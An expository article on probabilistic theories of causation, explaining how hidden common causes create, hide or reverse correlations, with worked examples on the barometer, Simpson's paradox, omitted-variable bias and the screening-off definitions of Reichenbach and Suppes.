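# Hidden Common Causes and the No-Confounding Assumption in Probabilistic Theories of Causation

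## Causes as probability-raisers, and three sources of a correlation

Probabilistic theories of causation are philosophical theories based on the idea that a cause changes the probability of its effect. On this view, smoking causes lung cancer because smokers are more likely to get it than non-smokers, even though many smokers never do. Hans Reichenbach developed the first full theory of this kind in a book published in 1956, three years after his death. The statistician I. J. Good published another in 1961 and 1962, and the philosopher Patrick Suppes published a third in 1970. Epidemiologists, economists and computer scientists now use related ideas to infer causes from data when they can't run experiments.

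These theories all face the difficulty that two things can make each other more probable because a third thing causes both, even though neither causes the other. If the third thing is not among the variables an investigator considers, it is a hidden common cause, and the dependence it produces can easily be mistaken for causation. Inferring causes from probabilities therefore requires a condition that excludes hidden common causes. "No-confounding assumption" is a general name for the many such conditions, of different strengths, that philosophers and statisticians have proposed.

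### From regularities to probabilities

On the older view, which goes back to David Hume, a cause is always followed by its effect. In 1739 Hume defined a cause as an object that comes before another and is next to it, where every object like the first stands in the same relation to objects like the second. Taken strictly, this means that smoking does not cause lung cancer, since some smokers never develop it.

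John Stuart Mill saw the difficulty in 1843. In his example, which Luke Fenton-Glynn discusses in *Causation*, a person eats a dish and dies of it, though other people could eat the same dish and live. Mill answered that the real cause is the whole set of conditions, such as the dish together with a severe allergy, and that death invariably follows the whole set.

How well this answer works depends on why the regularity was imperfect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) gives two possible reasons. The first is that people's circumstances differ. For example, some smokers have a genetic susceptibility, and some non-smokers breathe in asbestos. Mill's longer list of conditions can account for these differences. The second is that the world may be indeterministic, as quantum mechanics suggests, in which case no list of conditions guarantees the effect.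 In *Probabilistic Causality*, the philosopher Wesley Salmon gives the everyday example of a car that skids on a patch of ice over which many other cars have passed safely. He calls it a "declaration of faith" to insist that a complete account would reveal an exceptionless law. That seems fair, since people identify the ice as the cause long before anyone has such a law.

A regularity can also hold without exception and still have nothing to do with causation. Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, credits Henry Kyburg with the example of table salt under a dissolving spell. All salt under such a spell dissolves in water. Salmon added the case of a man who takes his wife's birth control pills every day and never becomes pregnant. In both cases, the supposed cause doesn't change the probability of the outcome. The salt is exactly as likely to dissolve without the spell, and the man is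 exactly as likely to avoid pregnancy without the pills.

### The basic inequality and its two failures

The probability of E given C, written P(E | C), is the probability that both occur divided by the probability that C occurs. With this notation the simplest probabilistic theory fits on one line. C causes E if and only if

P(E | C) > P(E | not-C).

C and E stand for kinds of events, because the inequality is meant for general causation ("smoking causes lung cancer"), not singular causation ("Jill's smoking caused Jill's cancer"). Smoking satisfies the inequality even though some smokers never get lung cancer, while the spell on the salt does not.

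Unfortunately the inequality is symmetric: if C raises the probability of E, then E raises the probability of C. The proof takes three steps, assuming that neither event has probability 0 or 1. P(E) is a weighted average of P(E | C) and P(E | not-C), so P(E | C) exceeds P(E | not-C) exactly when it exceeds P(E). Multiplying both sides of P(E | C) > P(E) by P(C) gives

P(E & C) > P(E) × P(C).

Swapping C and E leaves this line unchanged, so the same steps in reverse give P(C | E) > P(C | not-E). Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 people in a town of 1,000 smoke, and that 45 of the smokers and 15 of the non-smokers get lung cancer. Cancer is then more common among smokers than non-smokers (15 per cent against about 2), but smoking is also more common among people with cancer than among those without it (75 per cent against about 27). If the inequality were enough for causation, lung cancer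 would cause smoking.

An obvious repair is to stipulate that causes come before their effects. Some philosophers accept this, while others would prefer a theory that explains why causation has a direction instead of taking it from the direction of time. The stipulation does not fix the other failure, which concerns common causes.

The standard example, due to Richard Jeffrey, is the barometer. When atmospheric pressure drops, the mercury in a barometer drops, and a storm often follows shortly afterwards. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the pressure drops on 20 per cent of days. On those days the mercury drops with probability 0.9 and a storm comes with probability 0.7; on all other days each has a probability of 0.05. If the pressure affects the mercury and the storms separately, then a storm follows on about 58 per cent of the days when the mercury drops and on about 7 per cent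 of the days when it does not. The drop in the mercury comes first and raises the probability of a storm more than eightfold, but nobody thinks that barometers cause storms.

Regularity theories had already run into this problem. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021), the cock's cry regularly precedes the sunrise but does not cause it. Papineau (1978) pointed out that listing more conditions, as Mill did, does not help much, because a falling barometer that nobody has tampered with, enough water vapour and the right conditions for droplets to form are together sufficient for rain. Probability adds a way of describing how the barometer differs from a real cause.

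### Independence and screening off

Two events A and B are independent when P(A & B) = P(A) × P(B), as with two tosses of a fair coin. Otherwise they are dependent, or correlated, and the correlation is positive when P(A & B) is greater than P(A) × P(B). In the invented numbers above, a drop in the mercury and a storm occur together on 12.8 per cent of days. If they were independent, they would occur together on about 4 per cent.

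A and B are conditionally independent given C when the same equation holds with every probability conditional on C: P(A & B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C). Reichenbach said that C then "screens off" A from B. Equivalently, P(B | A & C) = P(B | C), so for anyone who already knows C, learning A makes no difference to the probability of B. For example, pressure screens off the barometer from the storm, because on days when the pressure drops, a storm has a probability of 0.7 whether the mercury moves or stays where it was because the barometer is broken.

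The barometer's mercury also makes no difference to the probability of a storm on days when the pressure holds steady, and the definition of screening off should include this. Clark Glymour, in *As Time Goes By*, found that Reichenbach's wording shifted between independence given every value of a variable and independence given only particular values. Common usage now requires every value.

### Three explanations of a correlation

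Reichenbach held that a correlation between A and B has three possible causal explanations: A causes B, B causes A, or some third factor causes both (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle*, 2020). These can also combine. If A causes B while a third factor raises the probability of both, the correlation is partly causal and partly spurious. Dependence is usually called "spurious" when it does not come from either one causing the other. Correlation here is a relation between the underlying probabilities, not a pattern in a handful of observations, where unrelated things may appear related by chance.

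The alternatives are easy to draw in a causal graph, a diagram of variables in which an arrow from X to Y means that X directly causes Y, as in pressure → barometer. Whether a cause counts as direct depends on which variables are in the diagram. Smoking has an arrow to lung cancer if tar in the lungs is left out, but may not have one if tar is included. A path is any route along the arrows from one variable to another that visits no variable twice, whichever way the arrows point, so barometer ← pressure → storm is a path.

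Three variables in a row can form three structures. In a chain, X → Y → Z, the first variable causes the third through the middle one, as unprotected sex leads to AIDS through HIV infection. In a common cause structure, X ← Y → Z, the middle variable causes both of the others, as pressure does. In a collider, X → Y ← Z, the middle variable is an effect of both of the others. In an example from Papineau (2025), *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, anxiety and weight each raise blood pressure.

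In both a chain and a common cause structure, the middle variable screens off the two end variables from each other. Among people who already have HIV, those who caught it through unprotected sex are no more likely to develop AIDS than those who caught it some other way, since the route mattered only because it led to infection. The barometer reading helps predict the storm because it is evidence about the air pressure, which causes both, so the reading adds nothing once the pressure is known.

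If each variable is independent of its non-effects given its direct causes (the causal Markov condition), the probability of any combination of values in a chain from X through Y to Z is P(x) × P(y | x) × P(z | y). By the definition of conditional probability, P(x) × P(y | x) equals P(y) × P(x | y). Substituting this gives P(y) × P(x | y) × P(z | y), which is the formula for Y as a common cause of X and Z. A common cause can therefore produce any distribution that a chain can, and no amount of data on the three variables alone would distinguish the two.

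A collider behaves in the opposite way. Its two causes are independent but become dependent once the effect is given. Suppose that half of a population is anxious and half is overweight, independently of each other, and that high blood pressure occurs in exactly those people who are anxious, overweight or both. The population then divides into four equal groups, three of which have high blood pressure. Two of those three are overweight, so a person with high blood pressure has a 2/3 probability of being overweight. If the person is not anxious, the probability rises to 1, because being overweight is the only other cause. If the person is anxious, it falls to 1/2. Real cases are less simple, but Papineau expects the same negative correlation between anxiety and being overweight among people with any given level of hypertension.

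This is why Papineau counts two quantities as "causally linked" if one causes the other or they share a common cause, but not if they only share an effect. A shared effect does not by itself produce a correlation, but selecting cases by the value of that effect does. A researcher may do this without noticing, for instance by recruiting patients from a blood pressure clinic. Anxiety and weight would be correlated in that clinic even though none of Reichenbach's three explanations applied. His list is therefore a claim about the world that is open to counterexamples, not a theorem of probability.

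### Seeing and setting

Conditioning on a variable means looking only at the cases where it has a certain value, not making it have that value. Nancy Cartwright (1979), in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, illustrated the difference with a letter from TIAA, a company that insures college teachers. TIAA wrote that its policyholders live longer on average than people insured by ordinary commercial companies, but that it would not be true to tell Cartwright that buying a policy would make her live longer. Presumably whatever gives college teachers long lives was at work before they bought any insurance. Cartwright argued that the difference between an effective strategy, such as giving up smoking, and a useless one, such as buying that policy, depends on causal laws, not on laws of association, which only describe how often things occur together.

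An intervention sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer influence it while the rest of the system works as before. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(X = x) for setting X to x. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill with the gas turned up high. If someone pours in kerosene and lights it with a match to produce a low flame, the meat will be rare, but the gas stays on high. On a graph, an intervention removes every arrow that points into the variable and keeps the others, so it can change the variable's effects but not its causes. A randomised trial is meant to do the same thing by assigning the drug by coin flip, so that a patient's education or health insurance doesn't affect who takes it.

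For the barometer the two probabilities come out far apart. Seeing the mercury drop raises the probability that the pressure has dropped from 0.2 to about 0.82, and the storm becomes correspondingly likely:

P(storm | mercury drops) = 0.82 × 0.7 + 0.18 × 0.05 ≈ 0.58.

Forcing the mercury down with a pump leaves the pressure outside as it was, and so the old weights stay:

P(storm | do(mercury drops)) = 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.18.

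That is the ordinary frequency of storms. Statisticians call a gap of this kind confounding when common causes produce it.

Interventions also break the symmetry of the basic inequality. If smoking causes cancer and not the other way round, making people smoke would raise their rate of cancer, but giving people cancer would not make them have smoked. Still, a theory of causation cannot simply replace P(E | C) with P(E | do(C)), because do(C) is not an event in the original probability distribution, and working out its consequences takes some knowledge of which arrows to remove. In the barometer example this was easy because we already knew about atmospheric pressure. An observer who had never heard of pressure and had only records of the mercury and the weather would find storms on 58 per cent of days when the mercury fell and 7 per cent of other days. The same records would fit a world in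 which falling mercury caused storms.

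## How a hidden common cause creates, hides or reverses a dependence

The strength of the dependence between the mercury and the storms follows exactly from how often the pressure drops and how much each of them depends on the pressure. The same calculation works for any common cause that is either present or absent, and investigators can use it to tell which common causes they can safely ignore.

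### The covariance identity

The covariance of two events is the probability that both occur, minus what that probability would be if they were independent:

Cov(X, Y) = P(X & Y) − P(X) × P(Y).

It is positive when the events are positively correlated and zero when they are independent. Now suppose that U is a common cause of X and Y, that neither of them causes the other, and that U screens off X from Y. To keep the formulas short, write p for P(U), x₁ and x₀ for the probability of X with and without U, and y₁ and y₀ for the probability of Y with and without U. Since X and Y are independent among cases with U and among cases without it,

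P(X & Y) = p x₁y₁ + (1 − p) x₀y₀

P(X) × P(Y) = [p x₁ + (1 − p) x₀] × [p y₁ + (1 − p) y₀].

Multiplying out the second line and subtracting it from the first leaves p(1 − p)(x₁y₁ − x₁y₀ − x₀y₁ + x₀y₀), and the last bracket is (x₁ − x₀)(y₁ − y₀). In the usual notation, then,

Cov(X, Y) = P(U)(1 − P(U)) × [P(X | U) − P(X | not-U)] × [P(Y | U) − P(Y | not-U)].

Chvátal, Matúš and Zwólš (2016), in *Patterns of conjunctive forks*, trace this identity to Reichenbach's 1956 book.

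The right-hand side is a product, so it is nonzero only if U varies and makes a difference to both X and Y. Oxygen matters to both lighting a stove and lighting a candle, but it creates no correlation between them because every kitchen has it. The factor P(U)(1 − P(U)) is largest, at 0.25, when U is present half the time. If U is present in 1 per cent of cases, the covariance cannot exceed about 0.01, however strongly U acts. If U makes X more likely and Y less likely, the covariance is negative.

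Chvátal and colleagues also restate the identity for the correlation coefficient, which is the covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. The correlation of X with Y equals the correlation of X with U times the correlation of U with Y. A common cause that has a correlation of 0.5 with each of two effects therefore produces a correlation of 0.25 between the effects.

A common cause with more than two values can strongly affect two variables and still leave them uncorrelated. Suppose that U is low, medium or high with equal probability, that X has probability 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 at the three levels, and that Y has probability 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1. The probability of X rises steadily with U, while that of Y rises and then falls back, so the covariance of X and Y is exactly zero.

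Reichenbach's illustration was a travelling theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights, because they eat together and the food is sometimes bad. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the food is tainted on one night in ten, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 on those nights and 0.1 on the others, which makes 0.17 overall. Both are ill with probability 0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.073, whereas independence would give 0.17 × 0.17 = 0.0289. The difference is 0.0441, which is also what the identity gives (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7).

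When the leading lady is ill, the leading man is ill with probability 0.43, compared with 0.12 when she is well. Her illness therefore gives his understudy good reason to get ready, although curing her would not make him any less likely to be ill. Even when both are ill, the probability that the food was bad is only 88 per cent, because the two sometimes fall ill separately on the same night. The correlation is evidence that a common cause exists, but not that it was at work on a particular evening.

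### An example population

A single invented population will serve for the rest of the discussion. It may help to think of U as an inherited trait, X as a habit and Y as an illness. Half of the population has U. Of the people with U, 80 per cent have the habit, against 20 per cent of the people without it. The illness strikes 50 per cent of people with U and 10 per cent of people without it, and the habit has no effect on it at all. In a town of 1,000 people the numbers are:

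| Group | People | Ill | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| U and X | 400 | 200 | 0.5 |
| U but not X | 100 | 50 | 0.5 |
| X but not U | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 400 | 40 | 0.1 |

Of the 500 people with the habit, 210 are ill, so P(Y | X) = 0.42. Of the 500 without it, 90 are ill, so P(Y | not-X) = 0.18. A researcher who did not know about U would find the illness more than twice as common among people with the habit.

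Setting X gives a different result. If everyone took up the habit, half the town would still have U, and the rate of illness would be 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30. The rate would be the same if everyone gave it up, so the whole observed difference of 0.24 is confounding. It arises because U raises the rate of illness, and 80 per cent of the people with the habit have U, compared with 20 per cent of the others.

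*Bounding the Risk Difference Bias Given Incomplete Parameters* (Arah 2026) gives the general formula for the error in such a comparison. For a two-valued U, the error is the difference U makes to the risk of illness among people without X, multiplied by the difference in how common U is between people with X and people without it. Here that is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The formula also holds when X affects the risk, even if its effect differs between people with and without U, provided that the effect is averaged over the people who actually have X. The observed difference is this average effect plus the error, which can have the opposite sign to the effect.

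### Smokers who exercise

The classic case comes from Cartwright's 1979 paper. Suppose that smoking causes heart disease, that exercise prevents it, and that smokers exercise more than non-smokers. For illustration, suppose also that half of the population exercises, that 80 per cent of exercisers and 20 per cent of non-exercisers smoke, and that the probability of heart disease is 0.5, plus 0.1 for people who smoke and minus 0.4 for people who exercise.

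| | Exercisers | Others | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.28 |
| Non-smokers | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.42 |

Smoking raises the risk by 0.1 among both exercisers and non-exercisers. In the whole population, though, smokers have a risk of 0.28 and non-smokers 0.42, so smoking appears protective. The error from confounding is −0.4 × 0.6 = −0.24, which outweighs the real effect of 0.1 and gives an observed difference of −0.14.

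A milder imbalance would hide the harm without reversing it. If 62.5 per cent of exercisers smoked and 37.5 per cent of the others, smokers and non-smokers would both have a risk of 0.35, so smoking and heart disease would be independent. Cartwright wrote that correlations in the background "may conceal the increase in probability" that a cause would otherwise produce. Smoking in this population fails the basic inequality even though it is a cause, unlike the barometer, which satisfied the inequality without being one.

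Cartwright needed only a correlation between smoking and exercise, whatever its source. Exercise itself would be a common cause of smoking and heart disease if it led people to smoke, but it's easier to imagine an earlier cause, such as a job that encourages both habits. The job would then be a common cause, because it would affect the heart through exercise.

### Simpson's paradox

In Simpson's paradox, an association appears, disappears or reverses when a population is divided into groups. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021), Karl Pearson described it in 1899 and George Udny Yule in 1903, but it takes its name from a paper Edward Simpson published in 1951. In Simpson's figures, about 61 per cent of treated men recovered, compared with 57 per cent of untreated men. Among women, about 44 per cent recovered with treatment and 40 per cent without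 it. Among all patients, 50 per cent recovered with or without treatment.

The reversal is possible because a group's overall rate is a weighted average of the rates in its parts, and two groups can have different weights. The smokers' 0.28 is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6, which gives most weight to the low rate among exercisers. The non-smokers' 0.42 is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5, which gives most weight to the high rate among people who don't exercise. If equal shares of smokers and non-smokers exercised, both groups would have the same weights and no reversal could happen.

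The rates must also overlap. If even the lowest-risk group of smokers had a higher risk than the highest-risk group of non-smokers, no weighting could make smokers safer overall. Pavlides and Perlman (2009) estimated by simulation that reversals occur in fewer than 3 per cent of randomly generated tables, but this figure is a poor guide to real populations, whose weights are not random. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, the share of recorded cases that ended in death was higher in Italy than in China overall, but higher in China in every age group. Italy's cases must therefore have been more concentrated in the age groups where death was more likely.

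The example population is also a special case of this, with an association in the whole population but in none of its parts. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, people who sleep in their clothes are more likely to wake up with a headache, but this association vanishes among people who drank the same amount the night before.

### When to pool and when to split

The divided figures are not always the right ones, but they are when the population is divided by a common cause. Exercise is a common cause here, so splitting by it shows the effect of 0.1. Weighting the two groups by their share of the whole population gives a risk of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.40 if everybody smoked and 0.30 if nobody did.

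But the same table can describe a case where the pooled figures are right. Hesslow (1976) pointed out that birth control pills promote blood clots through a chemical in the blood but also prevent them by preventing pregnancy, which itself promotes clots. The table fits this case if smoking becomes taking the pill, exercise becomes not being pregnant and heart disease becomes a blood clot, with every number unchanged, though the risks are unrealistically high for blood clots. The pill then raises the risk by 0.1 both among pregnant women and among the rest. But it also makes pregnancy much rarer, so a woman who wants to know how taking the pill affects her risk needs the pooled figures, which are 0.28 with the pill and 0.42 without it. Splitting by pregnancy would leave out the clots that the pill prevents by preventing pregnancy. Splitting by a common effect of the two variables would be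 just as wrong, because it can create a dependence where there was none.

We cannot tell the two stories apart using the probabilities alone, just as we cannot tell a chain from a common cause that way. Whether to pool or split depends on whether the third factor is a cause or an effect of the candidate cause, and that information has to come from outside the table. Philosophers have disagreed about the harder question of which causes to hold fixed in general.

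Sometimes the choice between pooled and separate figures also depends on the question. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley admitted about 44 per cent of male applicants to its graduate schools and about 35 per cent of female applicants. Dong, Cai and Zhao review the case in *Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding*. Most departments showed no significant bias against women, and a few admitted women at higher rates than men. An applicant's sex may influence which department they apply to, and some departments are harder to get into, so department lies on a path from sex to admission, as pregnancy lies between the pill and clots. The pooled figures include any effect along that path. But to find out whether committees discriminated between men and women, one has to look within departments, because that is where the committees made their decisions.

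Dong and colleagues also argue that a reversal doesn't prove confounding. Large marbles can be more likely than small ones to be red in each of two bags, but less likely when the bags are combined. Nobody supposes that one property of a marble causes another. They note that chance would almost never produce such lopsided bags, and they think total cholesterol is a stronger case. It is the sum of two kinds that have opposite effects on heart disease. In their invented data, total cholesterol has no association with heart disease overall, but a positive one both among people with low levels of the protective kind and among people with high levels of it. This discrepancy comes from adding together two kinds that work differently, not from a common cause.

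### The linear version

Many variables come in degrees. For these, statisticians usually fit a straight line and read its slope as the effect. Suppose that

Y = βX + γU + noise,

where β is the effect of one more unit of X, γ is the effect of one more unit of U, and the noise is unrelated to both. If X and U are correlated, then U can be written as δX plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with X. The number δ, the slope of U on X, is how much more U people have on average for each additional unit of X. It doesn't mean that X causes U. Putting this expression for U into the first equation gives

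Y = (β + γδ)X + (γ × remainder + noise).

A researcher who leaves out U and fits Y to X alone will therefore find the slope β + γδ, which is the true effect of X on Y plus the effect of U on Y times the slope of U on X. Econometricians call γδ omitted-variable bias. Peng Ding's textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) derives the formula algebraically and shows that it holds exactly in any data set. Statisticians name the formula after William Cochran, who credited Ronald Fisher.

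The formula gives the earlier results when absence is coded as 0 and presence as 1. In the example population, β is 0, γ is 0.4 and δ is 0.6, so the slope is 0.24. For the smokers it is 0.1 + (−0.4 × 0.6) = −0.14. The formula also lets us guess the direction of an error from the signs of γ and δ when their sizes are unknown. Suppose that a cup of coffee lowers a test score by 1 point, that a year of education raises it by 3, and that people have 2 more years of education for each additional cup they drink. The line through all the coffee drinkers would rise by −1 + 3 × 2 = 5 points per cup, even though another cup would lower each drinker's score.

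*Long Story Short* (2021) extends the formula beyond straight-line relationships to the flexible models that researchers now fit by machine learning. The formula also implies that researchers can increase the bias by holding fixed whatever they happen to have measured. Suppose that X is the sum of U, some noise, and a measured variable Z that has no effect on Y, where all three are independent and have variance 1. The slope of U on X is then 1/3. Holding Z fixed removes a third of the variation in X but none of the part that comes from U, so the slope rises to 1/2 and the bias grows by half.

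A "difference-in-differences" design helps to a degree by comparing how much an outcome changed in a group that received a treatment with how much it changed in a group that did not. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) shows that the bias in this design is again a product, so it is zero if any factor is zero. A hidden cause creates no bias if it is unrelated to who received the treatment, or if it is unrelated to the trend in the outcome, even when it strongly affects the outcome's level.

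### More data and the wrong answer

Larger samples reduce errors due to chance, but they don't reduce bias from confounding. Suppose a researcher who doesn't know about U studies the example population and reports the difference in illness rates between people with and without the habit, with 95 per cent error bars. With 40 people, a typical result would be 0.24 with a range from about −0.03 to 0.51, which includes the true effect of zero. The range would narrow to 0.22 to 0.26 with 10,000 people and to 0.238 to 0.242 with a million, and both of these ranges exclude zero.

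Significance tests fail in the same way. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, a test should report an effect in only 5 per cent of studies where none exists. In this population it would do so in about 40 per cent of studies with 40 people and about 97 per cent of studies with 200. Pollanen (2026), in *The Certainty Bound*, proves that the rate approaches 100 per cent as the sample grows, so long as the confounding persists and points in the direction the researchers are testing for. If one in ten of the effects that a field tests for is real, up to 69 per cent of its significant findings can be real when the studies are randomised. Under lasting confounding, the figure falls back towards 10 per cent, where readers learn nothing from a significant result. The figure would be higher in a field where only some studies are confounded.

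Collecting more variables need not help either. In *Asymptotic emergence of statistically supported false causal interpretation under unmeasured confounding*, Ramos (2026) considered researchers who cannot observe the real cause of an outcome but can measure more and more of that cause's other effects. These effects are all correlated with the outcome, but none influences it. The researchers test each one they measure and interpret a significant association as at least partly causal. Ramos proved that the probability of at least one false causal conclusion approaches 1 as the data grow.

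The false findings would also replicate. Repeating a study guards well against flukes and against researchers who try many analyses until one succeeds, but here the association is real, so a second study at least as large as the first will probably find it again.

The proof is short because any reasonable test will eventually detect an association that exists, and Ramos doesn't present it as a new result about which effects researchers can identify. The proof also depends on a rather naive procedure that treats every association as causal unless the test fails, and Ramos concedes that assuming the real cause is never observed is "overly pessimistic". Researchers who merely suspected a hidden cause would avoid the false conclusion, but they couldn't tell from the same data whether they were right.

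## Reichenbach, Suppes and Granger: no earlier event may screen off the cause

The researchers in Ramos's proof never ask whether something earlier explains an association. Reichenbach's definition of a cause includes that question and rests on a principle about where correlations come from.

### The common cause principle

Suppose that A and B are positively correlated and that neither causes the other. According to Reichenbach's common cause principle, they then have an earlier common cause, C, that meets four conditions:

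1. P(A & B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)
2. P(A & B | not-C) = P(A | not-C) × P(B | not-C)
3. P(A | C) > P(A | not-C)
4. P(B | C) > P(B | not-C)

Under the first two conditions, C screens off A from B, and under the last two, C makes each of them more probable. Together the conditions entail that A and B are positively correlated, since every factor in the covariance identity is then positive. On Reichenbach's view, A and B are correlated because each depends on C. In the example of the sick actors, C is the tainted food, and A and B are the two actors' illnesses.

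An event can meet all four conditions without being a common cause. Salmon reports an example by Ellis Crasnow about an office worker, Brown, who usually arrives at nine but on some days takes an earlier bus. On exactly those days, his secretary has coffee ready and a visitor is waiting. The early bus screens off the coffee from the visitor and raises the probability of both, but it causes neither. Their common cause is a telephone call the day before, in which the secretary arranged the meeting. The bus meets the conditions only because Brown takes it whenever he has a meeting like this.

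The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* points out that some common causes also fail the conditions. Suppose the two actors also catch colds in a draughty train they share. Their illnesses would then be correlated even on nights when the food was good, so screening off one from the other would require conditioning on both the food and the train. Salmon notes that Reichenbach allowed C to stand for "at least one of the causes", but that doesn't generally work either, because the actors are more likely to fall ill together on nights with both causes than on nights with only one.

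### Reichenbach's definition of a cause

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Reichenbach's definition as follows. C is a cause of E if and only if

1. C occurs before E,
2. P(E | C) > P(E | not-C), and
3. no event that occurs earlier than C, or at the same time, screens off C from E.

The first two clauses are the basic inequality with a time order added. The third is Reichenbach's no-confounding assumption. It rules out the barometer as a cause of the storm, because the drop in pressure comes before the drop in the mercury and screens it off from the storm. If the common cause principle is true, the clause should exclude every earlier event that is correlated with E without causing it, since each such correlation has an earlier common cause that screens it off. But the principle does not imply the converse, that C fails to cause E whenever some earlier event screens them off, and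 most of the definition's problems arise from this.

The clause excludes events later than C because, if they counted, nothing that works entirely through intermediate steps would be a cause. For example, HIV infection screens off unprotected sex from AIDS, yet unprotected sex causes AIDS. The clause still covers every common cause of C and E, because a common cause has to come before C.

### Suppes's prima facie and spurious causes

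Suppes independently arrived at a similar definition in his 1970 book, where he named the stages of the reasoning. *Conflicting Intuitions about Causality* (Suppes 1984) restates them. B is a *prima facie* cause of A (a cause at first sight) if B occurs earlier than A and P(A | B) > P(A). A prima facie cause is *spurious* if there is a partition of earlier events such that, given any member of the partition, B makes no difference to the probability of A. A partition is a set of events of which exactly one must occur, such as "the pressure drops" and "the pressure does not drop". A *genuine* cause is a prima facie cause that is not spurious.

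Suppes illustrated the first definition with data on inoculation against cholera, which Greenwood and Yule published in 1915.

| | Not attacked | Attacked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculated | 276 | 3 | 279 |
| Not inoculated | 473 | 66 | 539 |
| Total | 749 | 69 | 818 |

Of the 279 inoculated people, 276 escaped cholera, a proportion of 0.989. Of all 818 people, 749 escaped it, a proportion of 0.916 (Suppes's paper prints 0.912). Inoculation is therefore a prima facie cause of escaping cholera.

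This table alone cannot show that inoculation is a genuine cause. Perhaps careful people boiled their drinking water and also sought inoculation, and the inoculation itself did nothing. Partitioning people into careful and careless would then screen off inoculation from escaping the disease. To call inoculation a genuine cause is to claim that no such partition exists.

Suppes's definition refers to a whole partition, while Reichenbach's clause refers to a single event, and this difference can change what counts as a cause. Suppose that inoculation protected everyone except people who drank only boiled water, to whom it made no difference. Drinking only boiled water would then be an earlier event that screens off inoculation from escaping cholera. Read strictly, Reichenbach's clause would imply that inoculation does not protect against cholera at all, which is plainly wrong. With the partition,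 inoculation remains a genuine cause because it makes a difference to everyone else.

Suppes also had a reason for the clause that was unrelated to common causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Suppes' Motivation for the No-screening-off Condition* explains it with a set of probabilities that fits the following story. A driver can take the motorway, the coast road or the hill road. Her probability of arriving on time is 0.5 by the motorway or the coast road and zero by the hill road. On half of all mornings the hill road is closed, and she is equally likely to take either of the other two. On the remaining mornings she takes the hill road half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. Overall, she arrives on time with probability 0.5 if she takes the motorway and 0.3 if she doesn't. But when the hill road is closed, the probability is 0.5 whether or not she takes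 the motorway. Suppes argued that on such a morning taking the motorway does not cause her to arrive on time, because the closure had already fixed the probability at 0.5.

This argument relies on a single event. On mornings when the hill road is open, taking the motorway helps (0.5 against about 0.17), so the partition into closed and open mornings would not make it a spurious cause. Spohn (1983), in *Probabilistic Causality: from Hume via Suppes to Granger*, reports that Suppes gave both versions in his 1970 book and did not choose between them. For particular events, Spohn required that the screening event actually happened, since almost any cause would be spurious given some possible past that never took place. This suits the driver on a particular morning. For general claims, such as that smoking causes cancer, there is no single actual past to check, so the partition is the better choice.

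### If any earlier event counts

Both definitions depend on which events there are. The most liberal view is that any condition on the state of the world counts as an event, however strange.

In a deterministic world, the complete state at any one time fixes the complete state at every other time. Let D be the event that, on the day before the inoculations, the world is in one of the states from which a given person goes on to escape cholera. D occurs before the inoculation, and the person escapes cholera if and only if D occurs. The probability of escaping is therefore 1 given D and 0 given not-D, whether or not the person is inoculated. D and not-D form a partition that screens off inoculation from escaping cholera, so inoculation is a spurious cause. The same argument applies to any cause and effect, so a deterministic world would contain no genuine causes.

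Arntzenius (1993), in *The Common Cause Principle*, gives a version for any two correlated events. Either both occur, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. In a deterministic world, each of these four outcomes corresponds to a set of earlier states, and no correlation remains within any set because the set already determines whether each event occurs. The same construction works at any later time, so screening off gives no reason to place the common cause in the past. This is a problem for Reichenbach, who hoped to explain the direction of time partly by the fact that common causes come before their effects.

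The problem remains even if one rejects D as an absurd event that nobody could describe, and Suppes conceded that it does not require determinism. Once the data are in, he wrote, it is easy to define artificial events "that render any prima facie cause spurious", so long as no probability is 0 or 1. In the cholera data, if no two of the 818 people were born at the same instant, we can list the birth instants of the 69 who fell ill. These births happened long before the inoculations. Everyone born at a listed instant got cholera and nobody else did, so inoculation makes no difference in either group.

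Suppes noted that statisticians would consider it a scandal to construct an event in this way, and that a scientist would want fresh data before taking it seriously. Fresh data would rule out the birth instants, because a list drawn up after one outbreak would not predict who fell ill in the next, but it would not rule out D, which would be a perfect predictor in every outbreak. Suppes therefore proposed restricting the definition so that a cause is genuine relative to a given set of concepts, and only events that those concepts can define count against it. The concepts that epidemiologists use do not include instants of birth or states of the whole world.

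### If only some events count

The restriction lets inoculation count as a genuine cause, but it lets spurious causes count too. If the set contains only the mercury and the storm, then falling mercury is a genuine cause of storms, because nothing in the set screens it off. In the example population, the habit is a genuine cause of the illness relative to a set that leaves out the trait U. Both results follow from applying the definition correctly when the common cause is outside the set.

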